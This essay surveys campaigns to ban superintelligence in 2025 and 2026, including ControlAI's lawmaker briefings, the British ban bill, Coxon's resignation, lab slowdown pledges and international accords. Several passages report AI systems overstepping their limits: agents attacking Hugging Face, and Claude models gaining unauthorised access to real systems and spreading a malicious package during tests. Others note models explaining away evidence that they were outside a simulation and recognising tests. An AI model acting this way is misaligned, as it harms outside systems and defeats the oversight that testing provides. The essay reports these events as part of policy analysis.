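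Delaying a country that violates the treaty also has some value. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb 21 years after it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar delay in building superintelligence would be valuable mainly if researchers used it to solve the alignment problem.

### Is a treaty too weak?

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* finds Yudkowsky and Soares sincere but their remedy disappointing. The reviewer compares it to warning that drug cartels are about to fight a war in your street and then asking the homeowners' association to condemn violence. "A treaty cannot do the thing they ask," the reviewer writes. The Kellogg–Briand Pact, which outlawed war a decade before the Second World War, shows how little a solemn promise can achieve. The reviewer also complains that the book never mentions the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which a United Nations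 body would have supervised all nuclear projects and the United States would then have destroyed its bombs. That plan failed, even though the reviewer considers the conditions then much better than today's.

The November draft resembles the Baruch Plan more than the Kellogg–Briand Pact. Unlike the pact, it requires inspections and threatens to destroy any necessary equipment that escapes them. The Baruch Plan also had inspections and penalties, but it never took effect. The Soviet Union objected to, among other things, letting the United States keep its bombs until the controls were working. MIRI's draft avoids that dispute by making both powers stop together, though the Americans would have to give up a lead. But it offers nothing to persuade a government that expects to win the race and control the result.

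MIRI asked for a worldwide halt backed by military force. The reviewer was half persuaded by its warning but thought the request was too small. When pressed for something stronger, the reviewer could suggest only a world government, or hunting down everyone who knew how to build AI and refused to give it up, and did not expect either to work.

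## Campaigns to win legislators to a ban

MIRI wrote its treaty for leaders who might one day want it. Other campaigners are already asking politicians to support a ban, and their results help show whether politicians will consider a demand proportionate to the warning of extinction.

### A ban with two conditions

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The wording comes from the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026).

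The 2023 extinction statement made no demands. The 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence did, but its announcement mentions extinction only at the end of a list of concerns that begins with people losing their jobs. People with very different worries could therefore sign. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) grouped the two men with Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. By the end of October the Future of Life Institute had almost 65,000 signatures, including those of eight Nobel laureates and seven former members of the US Congress. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed the 2023 warning, were not among the names it publicised. Most of the politicians it named had left office, when endorsing a ban carries much less political risk.

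Signatories disagreed about whether they had called for a ban. Stuart Russell said in the announcement that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Which description is right depends on how long it takes to meet the conditions for lifting the prohibition. If scientists agree in five years that they can control a superintelligence, the prohibition will have worked much like the approval process for a new drug, but it will be permanent if they never agree. The institute did not specify who would judge whether there was a consensus, which probably helped it collect signatures.

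The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, its president, went further, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have reached this figure by subtracting the 5% who liked the unregulated status quo, but a person can want rules for today's chatbots without having a view on superintelligence. Even so, 64% is a lot of support for such a large demand. Many people who would reject an end to all AI development, as Americans did in the CBS News poll of September 2026, may accept a conditional ban on one kind of future system.

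### Forty-five minutes with a politician

ControlAI, the group that sent a truck round Parliament Square in 2023, wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence and takes its case directly to legislators. Andrea Miotti leads it, and its US director is Connor Leahy, who had accused AI safety researchers of cowardice for asking for less than they wanted. Since late 2024, its staff have been writing to British politicians they have never met to offer briefings. García Martínez explains how she does this in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

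A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. García Martínez opens with the twenty-two-word statement of 2023 rather than her own claim that AI could kill everyone, because the politician would reasonably ask how she knew. She hands over the list of signatories and explains who Hinton and Bengio are. When the politician notices that the heads of the AI companies signed too, García Martínez can discuss why they might be worried. She explains that developers grow AI systems from data instead of writing them line by line, so they understand little of what happens inside. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which must pass safety checks before the public uses them. If someone suggests that the chief executives are only hyping their products, she points to Hinton's resignation from Google and to employees who risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out. At the end she asks for a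 public signature.

The Center for AI Safety left policy out of its statement so that more people would sign. ControlAI now uses those signatures to win support for measures that some signatories, such as Amodei, oppose.

García Martínez found that 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. A parliamentarian assumed that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it. ControlAI's central argument is that most politicians have never had a serious conversation about the danger, so their silence does not mean they have considered and rejected a ban. That is plausible for the people she met, although J.D. Vance had read a detailed account of human extinction and still worried about China.

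By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians, and about one in three signed. People had told ControlAI at the start that no politician would endorse such strong wording. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) reports that the signing rate in Britain was later about one in two, and that 279 legislators had been briefed in all countries by March 2026. By August the total had passed 400, according to the group's home page, *Superintelligent AI*.

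*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives the fullest count of the British campaign. By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after meeting it. Applied to 160 people, that rate gives about 78 signatures, so more than a third of the 125 probably signed without being won over in a meeting, for example by email.

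lgonza compares this with other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which promotes a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 parliamentarians a year, and ControlAI gained about 94 a year with roughly three people working on it. Both writers belong to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, as they disclose, and they conclude that donors should give ControlAI more money. The arithmetic is sound, but the comparison also includes Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate law, which started in 2005 and had an Act of Parliament to show for it three and a half years later.

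### What the British signed

More than 100 British parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* by December 2025, when newspapers covered the campaign. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) accurately described a push for binding controls on the most powerful systems. The statement opens with the view of scientists and chief executives that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It continues, "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." The signatories then ask the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

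ControlAI wants a ban, but it combined its strong warning with a much milder demand for binding regulation, which a disclosure rule with fines would satisfy. The governing Labour party had already promised something similar, so its MPs could sign without opposing their leaders.

The signatories understood the demand in different ways. One argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) that the promised law should make it illegal to pursue superintelligence. Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP who helps to lead the campaign, described a more modest goal to Ahmed (2026) in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* She wanted formal recognition that superintelligence threatens security, "with guardrails put in place", and serious investment in Britain's own AI industry. She also hoped for global regulation.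 A government could do all of this without banning anything, and the investment might even speed up AI development.

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former Labour minister, also signed the mild text and then asked for much more. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, published during the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he argued that the companies would not stop by themselves. Demis Hassabis had said at Davos a few weeks earlier that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in, but Hunt saw no sign that they would. He thought governments could agree because none would benefit from losing control of its own military systems. He pointed out that states had negotiated nuclear reductions during the Cold War, and that 98% of countries had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. He argued that Britain, which had helped negotiate several such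 treaties, could lead again.

Near the end, Hunt reassures readers that Britain needs only targeted rules for the most powerful models, not "sweeping regulations". Most people would call a worldwide moratorium sweeping, but he may have meant that it would leave most uses of AI alone. His wording shows how a politician can make a very large demand sound moderate. The chemical weapons precedent is less reassuring than he suggests, because few governments expected large economic gains from those weapons.

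ControlAI's home page blurs the difference between a ban and binding regulation. It calls for prohibiting superintelligence, then states that more than 125 British lawmakers support "our campaign on preventing extinction risk from AI". A visitor would probably assume that all of them want a ban, but their signatures commit them only to binding regulation. By the very broad definition of lying that Leahy and Alfour used in 2023, this page is also a lie, although anyone who follows the link can read what the lawmakers signed.

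### Canada and the treaty

In Canada, ControlAI asked for the ban itself. By June 2026 it was collecting names for another text called *Campaign Statement*. Its supporters want Canada to negotiate "an international 'trust but verify' regime to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI", and they call protection from superintelligence, at home and abroad, a national security priority. The warning is also a little stronger than its source. According to the text, scientists and chief executives have warned of an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". In 2023 they said only that the risk should be a global priority alongside dangers such as nuclear war.

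The list has thirteen entries from across the parties. Twelve are individual MPs and senators, and Martin Champoux signed the other on behalf of the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a Quebec independence party. ControlAI's total of more than 30 Canadian supporters presumably counts each of the Bloc's MPs. A whole party's endorsement may have more influence in Parliament than the same number of individual signatures, but it is weaker evidence that each member has thought about superintelligence.

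One staff member met about 100 Canadian legislators in nine months. Twelve individual signatures from 100 meetings would be a far lower rate than in Britain, but the bigger demand may not be the reason. The text seems to have come after many of those meetings, so ControlAI may not have asked everyone to sign it. The Canadian work also led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, where Miotti, Leahy and the researcher David Krueger testified.

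In April 2026, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany had one supporter, Matthias David Mieves. The staff had evidently adapted it from the Canadian page, because it still named Canada as the negotiator.

### The British ban bill

On 8 September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the mild British text, introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill would make it a crime to develop a superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. In the bill, superintelligence means an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can overpower or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

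The bill would also ban some steps towards superintelligence. It would be an offence to deliberately make an AI system materially better at breaking into computer networks on its own, or to develop AI that carries out AI research with little human direction. Leading companies already work on such things, so the bill would affect existing work too. But most of those companies train their systems in America, and ControlAI believes that a superintelligence built anywhere could cause extinction. The bill would therefore also oblige the government to seek an international ban, without which the bill would not be a proportionate demand even by ControlAI's account.

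Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes Sobel telling the Commons that a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He added that "we need to take back control", using the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. He presented the ban as a matter of national security and sovereignty, which MPs discuss every week.

Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement, and to gather "a coalition of the willing" against what they called a threat to security at home and abroad. The signatories included fifteen former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

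| Text | What the signatories asked for | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| British statement, from late 2024 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems | 125 by May 2026, including 93 at Westminster |
| Canadian statement, by June 2026 | An international regime to prohibit superintelligence | 13 entries, one of them for the Bloc Québécois |
| British letter, September 2026 | A national ban and an international agreement | More than 70, all at Westminster |

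In Britain, the statement calling for regulation drew more supporters than the later letter calling for a ban. The usual comparison, 125 against 70, exaggerates the difference because the 125 include members of the devolved legislatures, while the letter came from MPs and peers. At Westminster, 93 supported the statement and just over 70 signed the letter, so the ban attracted at least three-quarters as many supporters as regulation. Many people signed both. Stan names five signatories of the letter, four of whom had already signed the statement.

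The two lists also come from different times. ControlAI had spent well over a year collecting names for the first. The letter came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and that attack may have persuaded some politicians who would have refused to back a ban in 2025. The milder text may also have prepared them for the stronger one. If so, ControlAI's success came partly from the gradual approach that Leahy had criticised, though ControlAI had publicly stated its final goal from the beginning.

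In Washington, too, the milder proposal has had broader support. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, sponsored a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes safety rules, MeriTalk reported. Companies that broke the ban would face "the corporate death penalty", according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office. ControlAI has also endorsed a milder bill, which would let regulators restrict or shut down a dangerous system and require companies to report certain incidents. That bill has sponsors from both parties, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* from Representative Lieu's office.

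### What followed in law

The British campaign had produced debates, an amendment and a bill by the autumn of 2026, but no statute. In March, Sobel and eleven other MPs proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* points out that the amendment might put a definition of superintelligence into law for the first time. The Commons had not considered the amendment when lgonza wrote in May.

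Sobel's ban bill was always unlikely to pass. Parliament scheduled its second reading for 13 November, but the government had already called the bill the wrong approach, and bills from individual members rarely pass without government support. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often introduce such bills to raise awareness.

Ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI, according to lgonza's count. But in a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". There is little sign that demanding a ban discredited the warning of extinction in Britain. The government refused the ban, and the demand for milder rules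 had not produced a law either.

*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), published in TIME on 23 September, urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Amodei had proposed the opposite in January, with stronger rules following stronger evidence. Miotti has the stronger argument if the next such event could be the fatal one. If it is more likely to be another break-in, waiting would be less dangerous, and a frightened parliament might then pass a ban that the current one would not. But ControlAI would still need to have briefed politicians beforehand, so that they understood the event and knew how to respond.

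### Jobs, children and data centres

Some campaigners who fear extinction think campaigns should begin with other concerns. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* sets out their case. In March 2026 a protest in San Francisco against the race to build AI drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. A 2025 poll had found that extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Meanwhile, many Americans were angry about lost jobs, chatbots that harm children and data centres in their neighbourhoods.

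Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First says that arguments alone will never outweigh the industry's money. McCoy argues that AI safety needs allies who can supply votes and crowds, and that people fight hardest over what is already hurting them. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, says that extinction is his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". He imagines a family in Ohio in which the father is uneasy about AI at work, a data centre is going up behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Everyone in that family has a reason to oppose the AI companies, even if they have never heard of superintelligence.

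The policy commentator Anton Leicht objects that such a coalition would drop the issue of extinction first. A moratorium on data centres or a child safety law can draw crowds, but may do little about the most dangerous systems. He also fears that a badly run popular movement would squander the experts' credibility. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the resulting laws will leave out the concerns of groups that stay out of politics.

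ControlAI's experience counts against the claim that politicians must hear about jobs first, since dozens of them signed a text that begins with the risk of extinction. It is weaker evidence about the public. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza estimates that these produced only five to ten signatures, so the campaign has relied on persuading politicians in private. A politician who signs after a good meeting faces no pressure from voters to stand by the signature when the government refuses, and McCoy's coalition is meant to create that pressure.

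Soares's complaint that talking only about lesser harms is dishonest does not apply to Sherman, who is open about what worries him most. But Sherman's history fits poorly with his theory, because he knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, which warned that everyone would die and demanded a worldwide shutdown.

### Who agrees to a meeting

The signing rate of one in two covers only politicians who agreed to be briefed, so it doesn't show that half of all politicians would support the campaign if someone explained it to them. ControlAI says it approached every British lawmaker, and the four legislatures have well over 1,500 members between them, so its 160 meetings reached perhaps a tenth. García Martínez had started with politicians who were already interested in AI. Anyone who found talk of extinction ridiculous could delete the email and would not be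 counted. But many of those who did not reply were probably just busy, and some thanked García Martínez for writing again.

Signing a statement also carries little political risk. About half of the Westminster signatories are peers, who never face an election, and signatories lose nothing if the government ignores the statement. García Martínez notes that parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that a briefing was a waste of time, so she judges their interest by what they do. A signature is better evidence of interest than a compliment, but much weaker evidence than a vote against one's own party. Only eleven MPs joined Sobel on his amendment, which did not propose a ban.

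These problems make it impossible to say what share of legislators would support a ban. They matter less for comparing the two British texts, because both lists of supporters come from the same unusually receptive part of Parliament. Within that group, ControlAI lost at most a quarter of its support when it moved from asking for regulation to asking for a ban. Politicians who have already accepted the warning do not seem to find the larger demand especially shocking. But the worry is mainly that extreme demands put off everybody else, and a list of supporters cannot show how many people were put off.

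## The warnings and promises of autumn 2026

ControlAI spent nearly two years taking its warning to politicians one meeting at a time. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he resigned on 8 September 2026 and said he was leaving the industry.

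Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 or so, but he gave no probability. Two senior colleagues confirmed this account of their beliefs within a day. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes both. Evan Hubinger put the chance above 10% within a decade. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve it. Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

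Marks's last remark fits two explanations equally well. Senior staff see more of the unreleased models, so they may be frightened for good reason. They also tend to own more shares, so anyone who thinks fear sells AI would expect them to sound the most afraid.

Support also came from outside Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who had said in 2023 that he expected a pause to need clearer evidence of risk, now backed the warning, as Chivers reported, and Irving added his own in October. But Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that a top Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's claim as a doom loop. The official objected to the warning itself, so Coxon could not have answered the objection by attaching a better demand.

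### The complaint that he named no remedy

Journalists raised a different objection. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wrote that a friend, a local arts reporter, had asked her what anyone was supposed to do about the impending apocalypse. Forlini found no answer in the post. Coxon had not suggested any legislation, a project that could be shut down, a leader who should resign, or a better way to study new models.

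She also wanted evidence, such as emails, screenshots or specific times when managers had ignored a warning. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and predicted that such generalities would produce "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, because he had revealed nothing new about either company. Even VandeHei and Allen, who thought it reckless not to take the insiders seriously, called the warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise".

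Forlini is right that Coxon named no law, but Coxon's thread did mention a possible remedy. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes him as writing that preventing a global race could require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". That is a pause, the fifth rung of the ladder of demands and far above disclosure. He also thought that the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American laboratories on the pace of development more viable. But he said only that a ban might eventually be needed, and his only direct appeal was for other researchers to "call for different conditions". A reader looking for something to ask a senator to do could easily have missed the mention of a ban.

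He became more specific in interviews. He told WIRED that Anthropic and OpenAI could start by agreeing to restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, and that wider international agreements might follow (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). This first step is smaller than a ban on all AI improvement, but it targets the development he feared most.

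His claim about his colleagues' beliefs needed only their confirmation as evidence. His other claim, that "neither company is acting responsibly", sounds like an accusation of negligence, and Lorenz was entitled to ask for instances. He had none to offer against Anthropic. He told WIRED that the company was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and that he did not believe it was cutting corners. He thought taking part in the race at all was irresponsible. That position is coherent, but a post about companies "gambling with our lives" will lead many people to expect a scandal.

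Specific evidence of lost control did exist, but it came from the companies. On 9 September, the day after the resignation, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one of them, as Gonzales recounts, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic had at first said that its models seemed to believe they were still inside a simulation. It now conceded that this claim had been too strong and found signs that the models had explained away evidence that they were not in one.

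### Does a witness owe the public a demand?

Forlini's view has some merit. People who are told only that they may die can do nothing but worry. A demand also gives the audience something to compare with the warning. This comparison is how the charge that the two don't match begins, but it is also how a speaker can show that they have thought the matter through.

Still, three years of pretraining research qualify someone to report how fast models are improving and what his colleagues say about it, but not to design a licensing agency. If Coxon had attached a bill to his post, much of the discussion would have been about the bill, as much of the discussion of Yudkowsky's article in TIME was about airstrikes. Hubinger and Marks, who both confirmed the claim, might also have hesitated to endorse a policy along with it.

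Others were also quick to make the demand that the post lacked. Within two days, Senator Bernie Sanders had promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, as Huamani (2026) reported. Forlini thought the post's lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak up, because they would not feel they had to prove a case.

A more modest duty seems fair. A witness who believes a remedy is necessary should say so when asked, and should not let people infer that little is required. Coxon met that standard, because he included the ban in his thread and answered when interviewers asked. The duty is greater when the witness accuses a specific person or group, since the accused can then reasonably ask what they should have done instead.

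### Two months short of his shares

Coxon's resignation is better evidence of belief than most, mainly because of its timing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) showed that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their stock. If he had waited until November, he could have published the same resignation post and kept some shares in a company that was about to go public. Researchers who left Google over safety had mostly worked there for years and presumably already owned their stock.

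The signal is weaker because he gained an enormous audience and still owned equity in OpenAI. That equity could have influenced him either way. A temporary ban on improving models would presumably have lowered its value, but if talk of doom is good advertising, his post would have raised it. It is clear, though, that he was not promoting Anthropic, the company he had just left, since, as he put it, he had nothing left to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

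Coxon's sacrifice shows what he believed, but his main claim was about people who had kept their jobs, and the replies are better evidence on that. Hubinger told the public, shortly before a share offering, that his employer had no plan for the problem he was paid to work on. Whether this hurt him depends on how investors react to such statements, and the two sides disagree about that. Hubinger's staying is not evidence against his belief, because someone who thinks superintelligence is coming anyway may want a say in how it is built. The Next Web read Coxon's decision to leave and Hubinger's decision to stay as opposite verdicts on that argument.

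### Nine hours on a Saturday

A week after the resignation, Soares (2026) asked in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*: if the leading companies are so worried, "why not just stop?" By then, the companies' chief executives had said they wanted to slow down.

Anthropic and OpenAI had been discussing a slowdown since the summer. On 4 June Anthropic called for a mechanism that would allow a globally coordinated pause, and in late July Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same week, 1,224 employees of leading laboratories signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which both companies endorsed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years. Anthropic co-founders Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan also backed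 it, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*.

The letter asked for less than the reaction to it suggested. Its signatories wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Like Barnett and Scher's "Off Switch", the letter asked for a means of restraint that somebody might later use.

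On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Musk was the only one of the four men who had signed the pause letter, and Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that its framing was wrong.

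But these endorsements were not binding, and they did not by themselves forbid any training run or set a common date for slowing down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed the obstacles, including competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump's resistance. They also observed that, in theory, any of the companies could have slowed its own work at any time. OpenAI did give something up, or at least postpone it, when it said it would not go public in 2026 while its safety efforts continued. That is stronger evidence than an endorsement, though a company can have several reasons for delaying a share offering.

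Eleven days after the essay, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council. They called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These requests belong on the lowest rungs of the ladder. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) replied for the Future of Life Institute that such calls were welcome but that the situation demanded more practical measures. He wanted every country to license AI systems before both development and release, make companies liable and executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, and bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from its market. Among those capabilities, he singled out recursive self-improvement, which Coxon had also chosen as the place to begin.

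### Permission to talk

Amodei made one specific request of the American government. He wrote that it would help for the government to mediate "or at least enable" discussions between laboratories. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to issue a narrow antitrust waiver, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

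*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that both remarks soon appeared in a lawsuit. On 18 September four people who paid for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs objected to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down by itself. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety, a far greater harm than the loss in subscription value that the lawsuit was about.

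A coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, but it is also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns, as a commentary in Lawfare argued. In *AI & Antitrust*, published by the US Chamber of Commerce in November 2026, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but would have welcomed guidance from regulators.

A waiver seems a tiny thing to ask for in the face of extinction. Whether it is too small depends on what keeps the companies racing, as a simple model can show. Take two companies and measure everything in percentage points of catastrophe risk. (The numbers are invented.) The risk is 20% if both race, 16% if only one does, and 8% if both slow down. Racing while the other slows wins a commercial lead, which is worth as much to a company as avoiding g points of risk, and the company that falls behind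 loses the same amount. Each company's total loss is then:

| | The other company races | The other company slows |
|---|---|---|
| It races | 20 | 16 − g |
| It slows | 16 + g | 8 |

If g is less than 4, each company will slow down whatever the other does. If g is between 4 and 8, neither will slow down alone, but each would rather keep an agreement than break it. At g = 6, for example, a company whose rival races loses 22 by slowing down and 20 by racing, while a company whose rival keeps an agreement loses 10 by breaking it and 8 by keeping it. In this range the companies need only a chance to talk and some way to check on each other, so a waiver could be nearly enough. If g is above 8, each company does better by cheating, and an agreement will fail unless somebody punishes the cheat. This last case is the true prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios used in its headline.

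The companies' sincerity matters in this model. If they believed that every risk in the table was twice as high, the two thresholds would rise from 4 and 8 to 8 and 16. A lead worth 10 points would tempt a company to cheat under the original estimates but not under the doubled ones. People who really expect catastrophe therefore need less enforcement, and a modest request from them makes more sense than the same request from people who are exaggerating. However, the model has only two companies, and they agree about the danger. One serious competitor in California or China who thinks extinction is nonsense would bring back the need for enforcement.

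### The White House Accord

On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments about the technology that companies already sell, though its title suggests something like MIRI's treaty. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their name for AI in general. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition.

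Reuters reported the first deadlines on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The auditors were due a month before the standards, so they may start work without knowing what to check.

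None of these requirements forbids a company from building or releasing anything. The accord belongs on the second rung, beside the Illinois law, which will require yearly audits from January 2028. The companies, including Meta and Nvidia as well as the laboratories that had been calling for a slowdown, promised to have auditors a year earlier. But the accord is voluntary, so it doesn't give a state the power to take a company to court, as a statute does. If a company broke its promise, the most a government could normally do is argue that the company had deceived its customers.

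In June, according to The Next Web, the administration had acted much more forcefully, invoking national security authority to force two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. This came closer than anything in the accord to the power to block models that Amodei had asked for, but it was a single intervention and gave companies no standing rule to follow.

### The Paris Call

Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI a week before he signed the accord. France pursued one anyway, and on 9 November six countries, including Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the Paris Call contained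 no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The phrase "where appropriate" would let a company skip any test it considered inappropriate without breaking its promise. Shared alerts could be more useful. OpenAI claims it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face, days after it happened. Such delays might be shorter if companies routinely warned one another.

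Andrew Lensen, a lecturer in AI in New Zealand, had explained in September why he expected little from agreements of this kind. In *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (Tribe, 2026), he compared two environmental treaties. Governments protected the ozone layer because the harmful chemicals had a clear alternative and were fairly cheap to replace. They missed the aim of the Paris climate agreement, where neither condition held. He thought the earlier AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris had turned out like the climate conferences. He would have loved to see a global slowdown, but found it very hard to imagine in the politics of 2026.

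### A limit measured in perplexity

OpenAI made the most ambitious offer of the season on 30 November, when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The Next Web described the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

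The proposal resembles the responsible scaling policies of 2023, which also tied more capable models to better safeguards, but all the laboratories would share one set of limits. If they all signed and kept to it, it would be a conditional ban on superintelligence and perhaps a proportionate demand by OpenAI's own account. In early December it was still only a proposal, with no limits in force.

An agreement like this needs a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a text piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If the pieces that actually follow had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

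perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

For a text of two pieces with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, this gives the square root of 2 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely continuations. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity that a developer could not go below without permission. People can also guess the next word of a text, so in principle their scores could go on the same scale.

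The idea has some appeal because any laboratory can calculate the number directly from the model's probabilities. A test of dangerous behaviour, by contrast, may fail if the model recognises it as a test, which recent models often do.

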